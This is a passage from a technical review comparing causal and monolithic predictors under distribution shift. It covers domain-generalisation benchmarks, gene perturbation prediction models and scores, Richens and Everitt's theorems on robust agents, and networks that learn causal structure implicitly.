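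Reddy and colleagues likewise attribute the results to hidden causes that differ between domains. In the food stamps task, for example, each state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. They simulated a causal feature that raises the target within every domain, together with a hidden cause whose average differs between domains. Linear regression on the pooled data gave the feature a negative coefficient even though it raises the target, and IRM, REx and group DRO made similar errors. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved predictions in new domains, as in Zuo and Wang's example.

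Their evidence that this happens in the real tasks is less convincing. They estimate how much information the domain gives about the target once all the features are known, and get values of around 2 for seven of the eight tasks. But a yes/no target contains at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right. Domains can also differ for reasons other than hidden common causes. For example, a state that changes its eligibility rules for food stamps changes the target's own mechanism.

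#### The flipped sign

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation to show that causal features do win when the non-causal ones are unstable. They generate the target as

y = ax + s b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. When s is still 1 in the test data, the model with all features does better, and when s is −1, the model with only x does better.

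The equation does not match the labels, because it computes y from r as well as x, which makes the features in r causes of y. Changing s from 1 to −1 alters the target's mechanism, which is the kind of change the theory excludes.

For example, let x and a single feature r be independent with variance 1, and let a and b both be 1. When s = −1, which flips the sign of b, the model with both features has a mean squared error of 5, and the model with only x has an error of 2. If the sign of a flips instead, the errors are 5 with both features and 6 with only x, so the "causal" model does worse. The simulation shows only that leaving out an input helps if its coefficient is about to reverse.

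A small change to the river chain gives the intended result. Suppose someone rewires the gauge so that it falls when the river rises, X₃ := −X₂ + U₃, leaving the mechanism of the river level unchanged. The monolithic rule's error rises from 0.5 to 3.5, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. So Machlanski and colleagues' point is correct, but their experiment does not establish it.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt state that they question only how realistic the theory's assumptions are, not the theory itself, and Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed. Differences between states, insurance types and racial groups are not known interventions, and there is good reason to think that several of the tasks omit some causes of the target and that the target's own mechanism changes, so the minimax theorem does not apply. Nastl and Hardt's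 practical advice to use all the features is well supported for someone with a table of survey answers or hospital records and no record of what changed. Their results provide little evidence about cases where an effect of the target is known to have been disturbed.

### Data that could show an advantage

Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to provide real benchmarks on which these methods succeed. A suitable data set would record which variables somebody intervened on, and would include the target's main causes and at least one informative effect. That effect would need to be disturbed much more in the test data than in the training data, while the target's response to its causes stayed the same.

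One of their two suggested medical examples is a model, built on records from 78 hospitals, for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk would send home the people who most need that care. The change between training and use is a known intervention on treatment, but a causal model could handle it only if the records showed which treatment each patient had received.

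The other example is a hospital database whose record system changed in 2008. Models trained on the raw entries became much less accurate after the change, while models trained on clinical concepts, which group different recordings of the same bodily quantity, largely kept their accuracy. Nastl and Hardt say this would support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. The difference may be due more to defining the variables properly than to choosing causes among them.

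Among the more recent data sets, the light tunnel data that Kostin and colleagues used in 2026 come closest to meeting the challenge, because the interventions are known and ICP beat the model with all inputs on them. But the light tunnel is a laboratory device, and there still seems to be no data set from medicine or social policy with an equally good record of interventions.

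## Gene perturbation experiments

Cell biologists have a kind of intervention record that medicine and social policy lack. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to silence one gene per cell, varying the gene between groups of cells, and then count the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in every cell. A gene's count indicates how active it is, which biologists call its expression. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) prepared two such data sets for *CausalBench*. The first, from K562 leukaemia cells, has 162,751 cells, including 10,691 unperturbed controls, and covers the silencing of 622 genes. The second, from the cell line RPE1, is about as large and covers 383 genes.

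The usual task is to predict the effects of silencing a gene that was never silenced in the training data. Causal structure should help because silencing a gene should affect the genes it regulates but not the genes that regulate it, unless there is feedback.

The task differs from the one in Scherrer and colleagues' simulations. A model receives the name of the perturbed gene, and often some control cells, and has to predict the expression of every gene. It receives no measurements from after the intervention, so a disturbed effect cannot mislead it the way the gauge misleads a monolithic predictor. These experiments therefore test how well a model predicts the consequences of an intervention, but provide little evidence about which inputs remain reliable after one.

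### How silencing differs from a hard intervention

Silencing is usually incomplete. Chevalley and colleagues kept perturbations that reduced the target gene's expression by as little as 30%, where they could measure it. The remaining expression may still depend on the gene's regulators, as in a soft intervention. They then removed cells in which the target's expression was above the 10th percentile in control cells. This brings the data closer to a hard intervention, but it selects cells by the value the intervention was supposed to set, so it may favour cells whose regulators were already keeping the target's expression low.

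Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which the standard loop-free graph cannot represent. Each cell is measured only once, at an unknown point in its development and division cycle.

Finally, many causes are missing from the data. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) lists the phase of the cell cycle, the packaging of the DNA and how well the silencing worked. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cycle, compared with 25% of controls. The researchers attribute this difference to chromosomal instability, which many of the perturbations cause and which makes these cells stop dividing. Silencing either of two unrelated genes can therefore change the expression of many others in similar ways, because both affect a state of the cell that has no variable in a graph of genes.

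### Deep networks and simple arithmetic

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep networks. Five (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models pretrained on expression data from very large numbers of cells. The other two are CPA and GEARS, which uses a network of genes with related functions.

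The first test used K562 cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The researchers compared them with an additive rule that uses no data on pairs:

predicted expression after A and B = expression after A + expression after B − expression in control cells

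All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule. The error was the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. The result was the same for other sets of genes and when performance was measured by the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

Causal theory helps to explain why addition works so well. In a linear structural causal model, the effects of two shift interventions add up exactly, whatever the graph, so knowing the graph could not improve on the additive rule. Activating a gene probably resembles a shift more than a hard intervention. With hard interventions, addition can fail. For example, if setting rainfall 2 above average raises the gauge by 2, and setting the river level 3 above average raises it by 3, doing both raises it by 3, not 5, because the river no longer responds to the rain. A correct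 graph could be used to predict which pairs of interventions have effects that don't add up.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for such interactions in 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. About 4% of the combinations (5,035) differed significantly from the additive prediction. The most common type of interaction was buffering, where the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. None of the networks detected interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from the control cells.

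The second test was on single genes that were not silenced in the training data, in K562 and RPE1 cells. One baseline predicts the average expression across all training perturbations, whichever gene is silenced. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b is the average baseline. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each silenced gene, and W is the fitted matrix. In the basic version, both sets of numbers come from a principal component analysis of the training data. The model has no causal arrows between genes. Genes whose expression varies together get similar numbers, so the model predicts similar effects from silencing them.

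None of the deep networks consistently beat either baseline. Only the linear model with P taken from perturbation data in another cell line consistently outperformed all the other approaches. Gene descriptions from networks pretrained on unperturbed cells helped only a little. Interventional data were thus more useful than much larger amounts of observational data, but the interventional data have to include the same gene silenced in the other cell line, so the intervention is no longer entirely new.

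In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep networks. Neither the deep networks nor the linear models in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests learn a causal graph, so the results do not show whether learning one would help.

### What the scores reward

These models can have high published scores even when they predict the effects of perturbations poorly. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports that GEARS's predictions for 509 unseen perturbations of K562 cells had a correlation of 0.977 with the observed expression of 5,000 genes. The correlation between predicted and observed changes from the control cells, called delta correlation, was 0.076. Using the average change in the training data as the prediction for every perturbation gave a higher delta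 correlation of 0.267.

A small example shows how the two scores can differ so much. Five genes have normal expression levels of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and silencing a sixth gene raises the first by 0.5. A model instead predicts that the silencing raises the last by 0.5. The predicted and actual levels have a correlation of 0.999, because most of the variation is between genes and has nothing to do with the intervention. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes is −0.25.

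Delta correlation has its own weakness, because a model can score well by predicting changes that most perturbations share. Viñas Torné and colleagues found that predicting the average perturbed cell gave a higher delta correlation than GEARS, scGPT or CPA in all ten data sets they examined. The models also scored higher on data sets where the effects of individual perturbations aligned more closely with the average effect. Across data sets, the correlation between this alignment and the model's score was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

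They therefore proposed measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from the control cells, which removes the shared effect. All the methods then scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead. The researchers also used the predictions to classify perturbations by whether they cause chromosomal instability. Only a fine-tuned scGPT did substantially better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It had therefore learned something about specific perturbations that the average baseline could not capture.

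Researchers still disagree about which scores to use. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better than simple baselines, and describes the question as unresolved. The choice of metric affects which method ranks first, but it matters less for the weaker conclusion that current models are poor at predicting the specific effects of silencing a new gene. Both Gao's scores and those of Viñas Torné and colleagues support that conclusion.

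### Similar perturbations and new cell lines

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, investigated why simple baselines do so well. They paired three pretrained encoders with the decoder from the recent STATE model, and compared each pair with a ridge regression (a penalised linear model) on the decoder's inputs. The table gives average delta correlations across four cell lines. The "far" perturbations have effects that differ strongly from every effect in the training data.

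| Encoder | Deep decoder, all | Ridge regression, all | Deep decoder, far | Ridge regression, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

Over all perturbations, the deep decoders and the linear regressions were about equally accurate. On the far ones, every deep decoder did worse than its regression, and predicting the average training effect already gave 0.073. The networks' accuracy therefore comes mostly from perturbations whose effects resemble those in the training data. For example, they predicted the effect of silencing *RPL6* well because it encodes part of the ribosome and the training data included other ribosomal genes. They failed on *SNAPC5*, which had no close match in the training data.

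A causal model should have its greatest advantage on these far perturbations, because it does not need a similar effect in the training data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test a causal model, so their results show only where such a test would be most informative.

Linear models have also done well at a different task, predicting the effects of a known perturbation in a new cell line. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe the effect of silencing gene p in cell line ℓ as

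effect ≈ V_ℓ U_p

where U_p is a short list of numbers for the gene, shared by all cell lines, and V_ℓ translates these numbers into expression changes in one cell line. Their method, BiPert, estimates U_p from cell lines in which biologists have already silenced the gene, and V_ℓ from other perturbations in the new line. It outperformed existing methods that use no external biological knowledge.

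A few-shot version of BiPert starts from the average effect in the known cell lines and learns a correction with 930 parameters, using as few as ten measured perturbations. Bengio and colleagues expected causal factorisations to allow this kind of fast adaptation, but BiPert achieves it with a shared linear structure and no causal graph. It needs data from silencing the same gene in another cell line, so like the interventional factor model of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues, it extends the results of past interventions to new settings.

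### Learning the gene network

A causal predictor for these data would first need a graph of which genes regulate which. Chevalley and colleagues tested how well existing methods learn such a graph. Some methods used only control cells, while others also used the perturbed cells and the name of the gene silenced in each.

Nobody knows the true network, so the researchers compared the learned graphs with biological databases and with the effects of the perturbations. For an arrow from A to B, their main statistical score measures how much the distribution of B's expression shifts when A is silenced. The score does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. In the river chain, a false arrow from rainfall to the gauge would score well because rain does raise the gauge reading.

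Methods that used interventional data did no better than methods that used only observational data, and methods based on causal theory did no better than others. The opposite happens in simulations. Chevalley and colleagues think the main reasons are that the methods scale poorly to large numbers of genes and don't make enough use of the interventional data.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods for inferring gene networks on both simulated and real cells. On the simulated data, they scored each method with F₀.₅, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and gives more weight to the first. With 10 genes and no measurement noise, the causal methods AVICI and DCDI scored 0.92 and 0.90. Mean Difference, a simple method that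 ranks pairs of genes by how much silencing one changes the average expression of the other, scored 0.80.

The advantage disappeared under more realistic conditions. With 40 genes and simulated sequencing noise, Mean Difference did best. Perturb-seq experiments measure thousands of genes, but DCDI failed to finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50, and another causal method, GIES, failed on networks of more than 80.

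On real melanoma cells, the methods produced very different graphs. For all 221 perturbed genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows. For 40 genes chosen for the quality of their data, the highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of DCDI. Mean Difference again scored highest, partly because it selects arrows by the same kind of expression change that the scores measure. The disagreement between methods is more informative than this ranking, because at most one of several conflicting graphs can be right.

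Prediction can also help with learning the network. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that predicts the results of perturbations nobody has performed. Adding these predictions to the real data significantly lowered the false omission rate of network-learning methods, which is the share of gene pairs left unconnected that showed a real effect.

### Predictors with a learned causal graph

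Few studies predict expression from a learned graph and compare the results with those of another method. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) is an early example. One of its baselines infers a gene regulatory network and uses linear equations to calculate how a perturbation's effect spreads through it. GEARS predicted the effects of unseen perturbations more accurately. However, the baseline may have been less accurate because the network was wrong or because the equations were too simple, and GEARS later did worse than predicting the average.

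More recent models learn the graph over a small number of hidden variables, each summarising the activity of many genes. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PerturbedVAE, which has two sets of hidden variables. One set describes the background state of the cell, and a contrastive training term keeps its values similar in perturbed and control cells. The other set responds to perturbations, and a learned loop-free graph connects its variables.

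PerturbedVAE, trained only on single-gene activations, predicted the effects of activating two genes together with a root mean squared error of 0.447 in individual cells. The error was 0.498 for STATE and at least 0.563 for three other foundation models. The next table compares PerturbedVAE with the additive rule on the K562 activation data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used for gene pairs.

| Score on unseen pairs | Additive rule | GEARS | PerturbedVAE |
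|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average profile (L2) | 2.54 | 4.68 | 3.72 |
| Delta correlation | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Error in individual cells | 0.442 | 0.586 | 0.449 |

The additive rule does better on all three scores. Jiang and colleagues emphasise a fourth, R² in individual cells, which is 0.98 for PerturbedVAE and negative for the additive rule. But by the usual definition, a model with a lower squared error on the same data has a higher R², so they probably calculated R² differently for the two methods.

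Removing the contrastive term raised the error on pairs from 0.447 to 0.463. No experiment removed the graph, so its contribution is unknown. The graph is also less causal than it appears, because each perturbation can change the strength of every arrow instead of leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

#### Replacing the causal decoder

*Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) provides the most direct test. Its model, GraCE-VAE, has an encoder that uses databases of protein interactions and biological pathways, and a decoder with a learned causal graph over hidden variables. In the decoder, a perturbation shifts the mechanism of one hidden variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The paper compares GraCE-VAE with a model that has the same type of encoder but a plain decoder, and with an earlier model, CMVAE, that has a causal decoder but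 doesn't use biological databases. The table shows R² for the genes that respond to each perturbation, for models trained only on single activations.

| Model | Biological databases | Causal decoder | Single genes | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMVAE | no | yes | 0.902 | 0.738 |
| Plain decoder | yes | no | 0.949 | 0.717 |
| GraCE-VAE | yes | yes | 0.945 | 0.785 |

The causal decoder made no difference in the single-gene tests, which used new cells but perturbations already seen in training. On unseen pairs of perturbations, it raised R² from 0.717 to 0.785, a gain of about three standard errors over ten runs. This pattern is what we would expect from causal theory, since a model doesn't need a graph to reproduce interventions already in its training data. The decoder also had no clear advantage on two larger data sets with only single perturbations seen in training.

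However, replacing the whole decoder changes both the graph's arrows and how the model represents interventions. Shifts to two hidden variables add together, at least before the decoder's nonlinear parts, and addition is already known to work well on this data set. A decoder with the same shifts but no arrows would show whether the graph contributes anything more.

Zhang, Li and Zheleva also did not include the additive rule itself. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest it would be hard to beat. In their tests on unseen pairs, CMVAE's error in individual cells was about 0.61, compared with 0.44 for the additive rule. GraCE-VAE improves on CMVAE, but reduced this type of error by less than 1% in its own tests.

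Gene perturbation data provide one modest result in favour of a learned causal decoder, and no evidence that a learned graph predicts better than adding up known effects. The true gene network might still be useful, but current methods cannot recover it reliably at this scale. A graph could help most on perturbations unlike any in the training data and on the roughly 4% of pair effects that adding up known effects fails to predict. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhang, Li and Zheleva score their models separately on those pair effects.

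## Whether networks without a built-in graph learn causal structure anyway

Most of the networks in the gene experiments had no built-in causal graph, and the large models that people now use for most prediction tasks don't have one either. They may still learn causal structure from their training data. If they do, a monolithic predictor could contain the same knowledge as a causal model, stored in a different form.

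### What robustness implies

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent robust to a large enough set of interventions must have learned a causal model. They define an agent as a system that makes a decision to obtain a high utility. This includes predictors, since a predictor's decision is its prediction and its utility is higher when its error is smaller. The agent may observe only some of the variables in its environment. Its regret after an intervention is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best decision rule for the changed environment.

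The theorems concern local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) whatever the other variables are doing. Setting a variable to a constant is one example, and adding a fixed amount is another. A mixture applies intervention σ with probability q and another intervention σ′ otherwise. If π_σ is the agent's decision rule after σ, the results are as follows:

- **Theorem 1.** If the agent has zero regret after every mixture of local interventions, its rules π_σ determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility.
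- **Theorem 2.** If its regret is at most δ, the rules determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ). The bound γ(δ) is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack weak ones.
- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, someone with a causal model whose probabilities are wrong by at most ε can choose decisions with regret proportional to ε, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

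The first two theorems hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are environments with finely tuned parameters, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and the best decision depends only on the outcome's average.

### Finding where the decision flips

The proof works out the environment's probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose the river is high on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. An agent that sees neither the rain nor the river must predict whether the river is high, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. We know the scoring rule and can see the agent's predictions after any intervention, but we don't know how the rain and the river are related.

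1. Make it rain. The agent predicts high water.
2. Set the river low by hand. The agent predicts low water.
3. Make it rain with probability q, and otherwise set the river low. High water now has probability 0.8q, so the best prediction flips when 0.8q = 0.5, at q = 0.625.
4. Calculate backwards from the flip: P(high | do(rain)) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

Doing the same for a dry day, with a river set high as the alternative, gives P(high | do(dry)) = 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so rain affects the river. If the river affected rain instead, they would be equal. In larger systems, the proof recovers one mechanism at a time, starting with the direct causes of the utility and moving back through the graph.

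An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could flip anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69. The estimate for rainy days would then fall between 0.73 and 0.89, and the one for dry days between 0.11 and 0.27. These ranges are still far enough apart to establish the arrow, but a weak effect of rain could go unnoticed.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes/no variables and a yes/no decision. With regret of up to 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal direction between the variables in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents rather than training them. They calculated the best decisions from the true environment and had the agent choose at random wherever the worse decision was within the regret bound. The simulation therefore confirms that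 the procedure can recover a graph from a robust agent's decisions, but it doesn't test whether training produces such an agent.

### How demanding the premises are

The agent knows which intervention has occurred, unlike most of the predictors in earlier experiments. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge to achieve low regret. But an agent that isn't told may be unable to achieve low regret at all. In the linear river chain, the best rule uses the gauge unless somebody has set it by hand, so the agent has to know whether that has happened to follow the rule.

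A predictor that uses only causal parents does not meet the condition either. Without an intervention, its mean squared error for the river level is 1, although 0.5 is possible. Its regret therefore stays well above zero even if it has learned the river's mechanism perfectly. The robust agent in the theorem must have learned the causal graph well enough to use each input when it is reliable, rather than always ignoring effects.

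A network can therefore be both monolithic and causal. It is monolithic in its inputs if it receives every variable plus a label for the intervention. If its regret is also low enough across enough interventions, its decisions encode a causal model.

The requirement on interventions is much harder to meet. The agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions on all the variables, including those it cannot observe, and also when some of its inputs are hidden. Such mixtures can produce any distribution of the variables, so no practical test could cover them all. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, set only one variable at a time. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. That part could be small, since a river predictor that only has to cope with tampered gauges has to learn when to ignore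 the gauge, but not whether rain causes high water or is only correlated with it.

The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for forecasting the river but not for operating a sluice. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to cases like the sluice, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Why the theorem does not favour modular networks

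The conclusion holds for any architecture and training method, so it gives no reason to prefer networks with a separate module for each mechanism. Even a huge lookup table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy it. The theorem also does not establish how much data each architecture would need to become robust. In simulations, needing less data was the clearest average advantage of structured models.

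The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent uses one to make them. Evidence that it does has to come from changing the network's internal state. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment that did this with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training.

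A network also cannot learn causal structure that its training data leave undetermined. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a network has to diagnose the disease in populations where either one has shifted. Records from a single population cannot show which causes which. Unlabelled records from a population where the disease is more common could, because the symptom would be more common there too. Richens and Everitt conclude that, in this sense, learning to adapt to such shifts includes a causal discovery problem.

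### Networks trained on many simulated systems

One way to supply the missing information is to include the results of experiments in the network's input. A prior-data fitted network trains on many simulated systems, as ACTIVA did, and then makes predictions about a new one from the examples in its input. Ideally, its prediction for an intervention t would be

p(y | do(t), data) = ∫ p(y | do(t), ψ) p(ψ | data) dψ

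where ψ is a possible causal system. This is the same kind of weighted average as ACTIVA's training target, and the network never has to output a graph.

Do-PFN and CausalPFN (both 2025) predict the effects of interventions from observational examples alone. Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach note in *MapPFN* (2026) that both networks predict a single outcome variable, so they can't describe how a whole population of cells responds. Stack, a recent model for cell data, can use data from only one experiment and does not train on simulated systems.

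MapPFN takes in several experiments. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a causal system at random and simulate undisturbed data from it.
2. Apply several hard interventions, each to one variable, and simulate the results.
3. Show the network all of these data and the name of a further intervention, and train it to produce the distribution that would follow.

In the river chain, for example, suppose the input shows that setting the rainfall changes the river and the gauge, and that setting the river changes the gauge but not the rainfall. If the system has no loops, then setting the gauge can change neither the rainfall nor the river. A network trained on enough systems could learn to make such inferences.

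Sextro and colleagues first tested this on linear systems of 20 variables, with about half of all pairs connected. MapPFN's predicted effects averaged 99% of the correct size, compared with 9% and 12% for two competing networks, but its average error was hardly lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.15 for both competitors.

For use on real cells, MapPFN was trained on 6,000 simulated gene networks of 50 genes. Each input contained undisturbed cells and the results of eight experiments. The simulator silenced a gene by cutting it off from its regulators. It also removed feedback loops, which real gene networks have.

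The real data came from melanoma cells in three states, one of which was the test case, and from leukaemia cells in a single state. The table compares MapPFN with five other deep networks and with a baseline that predicts no change. The "affected genes" score (maximum 1) measures how well a model identifies the genes whose activity changed. The error is the root mean squared error of the average expression.

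| Test | No change | Best other network | MapPFN, simulated training only | MapPFN, fine-tuned on real cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, affected genes | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Melanoma, error | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Leukaemia, affected genes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Leukaemia, error | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

On the melanoma data, the fine-tuned MapPFN network was clearly best at finding affected genes. On the leukaemia data, its lead was much smaller than the variation between data splits, and predicting no change gave a lower error than the network did. Sextro and colleagues suggest that MapPFN did poorly on the leukaemia data because only 23 of the 50 genes were silenced.

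They also included the simple baselines that did well in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests. On the melanoma data, predicting the average perturbed cell gave an error of 0.30, nearly three times that of predicting no change, probably because the average mixes cells from different states. On the leukaemia data, where all the cells are in one state, the average had the same error as the fine-tuned MapPFN.

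#### What the simulated training contributed

Three parts of the method improved its results on the melanoma data. The first was training on simulated systems before real cells, which gave a score of 0.62 at finding affected genes, compared with 0.09 for the same architecture trained only on real cells. The second was including experiments in the input. In the version without fine-tuning, removing them raised the error from 0.32 to 0.65 and lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.25. The third was reusing the same random noise in the simulator for every intervention on a system, which isolates the intervention's effect. With new noise each time, the score fell to 0.08.

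Training on causal systems and access to experimental results both improved the predictions. It's less clear that learned causal structure was responsible, because simulated training also teaches a network what cell data generally look like. A useful control would be a network trained on equally realistic simulated cells in which each perturbation affected randomly chosen genes. Sextro and colleagues also did not recover a graph from the network, so we can't tell whether its predictions were better where its implicit graph was more accurate.

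None of the competing models had a causal graph either, so the tests don't show whether MapPFN can do as well without one. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* suggests it may not, since a similar model there still made better predictions under intervention when given the true graph.

### Causal graphs in forecasting models

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, did recover graphs, from transformers that they had trained only to forecast time series. They measure how sensitive the forecast for variable i is to the value of variable j at ℓ steps earlier:

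H = E[(∂ log p(X_{i,t} | past) / ∂X_{j,t−ℓ})²]

H is provably above zero exactly when j is a direct cause of i at that delay, given four assumptions. These are that unmeasured variables don't link the target to anything that isn't its cause, every effect takes at least one time step, the input reaches far enough back to include all the causes, and no effects cancel out exactly.

Time order explains much of this. A forecasting model receives only past data, so its inputs cannot include effects of the value it is predicting. If every relevant variable is measured, the ideal monolithic forecast uses only the causal parents anyway. For example, yesterday's gauge reading adds nothing to a forecast of the river level if yesterday's level is known. If the level is missing from the data, the gauge reading is a useful substitute, but the forecast will be wrong after somebody tampers with the gauge.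 The theorem also applies to any model that fits the data well enough, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so causal learning is less "inherent" to transformers than their title suggests.

In simulations with 10 to 50 variables and up to a million samples, causal graphs were extracted from transformers by treating the inputs with the strongest influence on each variable as its causes. Overall, these graphs were at least as accurate as those from standard discovery methods, especially when the relationships were nonlinear or changed over time. Simpler methods needed less data when the relationships were linear. The transformers' graphs became less accurate as the number of hidden variables increased, although a discovery method that allows for hidden variables could correct many of the errors afterwards.

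Wang and colleagues compared the recovered graphs with the true ones, but their main experiments did not measure forecast accuracy after an intervention on the system. When they changed individual inputs by one standard deviation, the forecasts moved roughly as the influence scores predicted. This confirms that the scores reflect what the network uses, but not that the network is robust. The recovered graph keeps only the strongest influences, so it omits weak ones that remain in the network. The graph can therefore be correct while the forecast goes wrong when somebody sets an irrelevant input to an extreme value, as happened with the badly estimated weights in linear regression.

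In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi scored how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of its input changes. Across four transformer architectures, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations of familiar components. Like the correlation between dependent features and lost accuracy in the RepLIn experiments, this result does not establish that one causes the other. The architecture could affect both, and the tests did not involve interventions on a causal system.

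### When observations override interventions

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) varied what a network could use and checked whether its predictions changed. The networks were small language models with about 26 million parameters, trained from scratch on records of simulated systems with 5 to 12 variables. Each input contained a few records and a question about what would happen to Y if somebody set X to a given value.

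In the 50 test systems, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raised Y. Xun trained separate models on ordinary observations, on records in which somebody had set X, and on a mixture of the two. The table shows how many systems each model got right.

| Records in the input | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
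| Both | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy, so even perfect inference would get about 9% of directions wrong, which is enough to explain the four errors in the last row. The model given both types of record did much worse, even though its input contained the necessary evidence.

The network had nevertheless learned to use that evidence. When Xun deleted the observational records from its input, without retraining, the network found the correct direction in 7 of 9 systems. In a larger test, replacing the observed values with zeros raised the number of correct directions from 16 to 25 out of 33. Xun then copied the network's internal activity from a run with zeros into a run with the real observations. In the early layers, copying activity at the positions of the observational records reproduced almost the whole effect of the zeros, while copying it elsewhere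 did little. The way the network processes the observations is therefore a cause of its errors.

This experiment tested the effect of using interventional evidence, not the effect of using a causal graph. The task doesn't need a graph, because the interventional records show directly how Y responds when somebody sets X. MapPFN has the harder task of predicting the effect of an intervention that is absent from its input.

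The same limitation applies to a test on unseen graphs of 13 to 16 variables, larger than any in training. The model with only interventional records gave readable answers for 16 of 20 systems, with the correct direction in 12 and the wrong one in two. This suggests that it can ignore additional variables, but it did not have to work out how they were connected.

The models had also learned a shortcut. X raised Y in every training and test system, so a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. On CLadder, a benchmark that includes effects in both directions, the models predicted an increase for about 96% of the negative effects. Xun then retrained them on systems with effects in both directions. The model with interventional records learned to identify the direction of an effect in systems like its training data, where its estimated effects averaged 74% of their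 true size. On CLadder, it still tended to predict increases. The model with both types of record learned almost nothing.

Larger models had the same problem with observational records. At 0.93 billion parameters, the model trained on both observational and interventional records got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 systems for which it gave readable answers, compared with 3 of 50 for the model trained only on interventional records. But the interventional-only model found the correct direction in only 14 systems, down from 41 for its smaller version. Xun could not separate the effect of size from that of the training settings, and both sizes are far smaller than today's leading language models.
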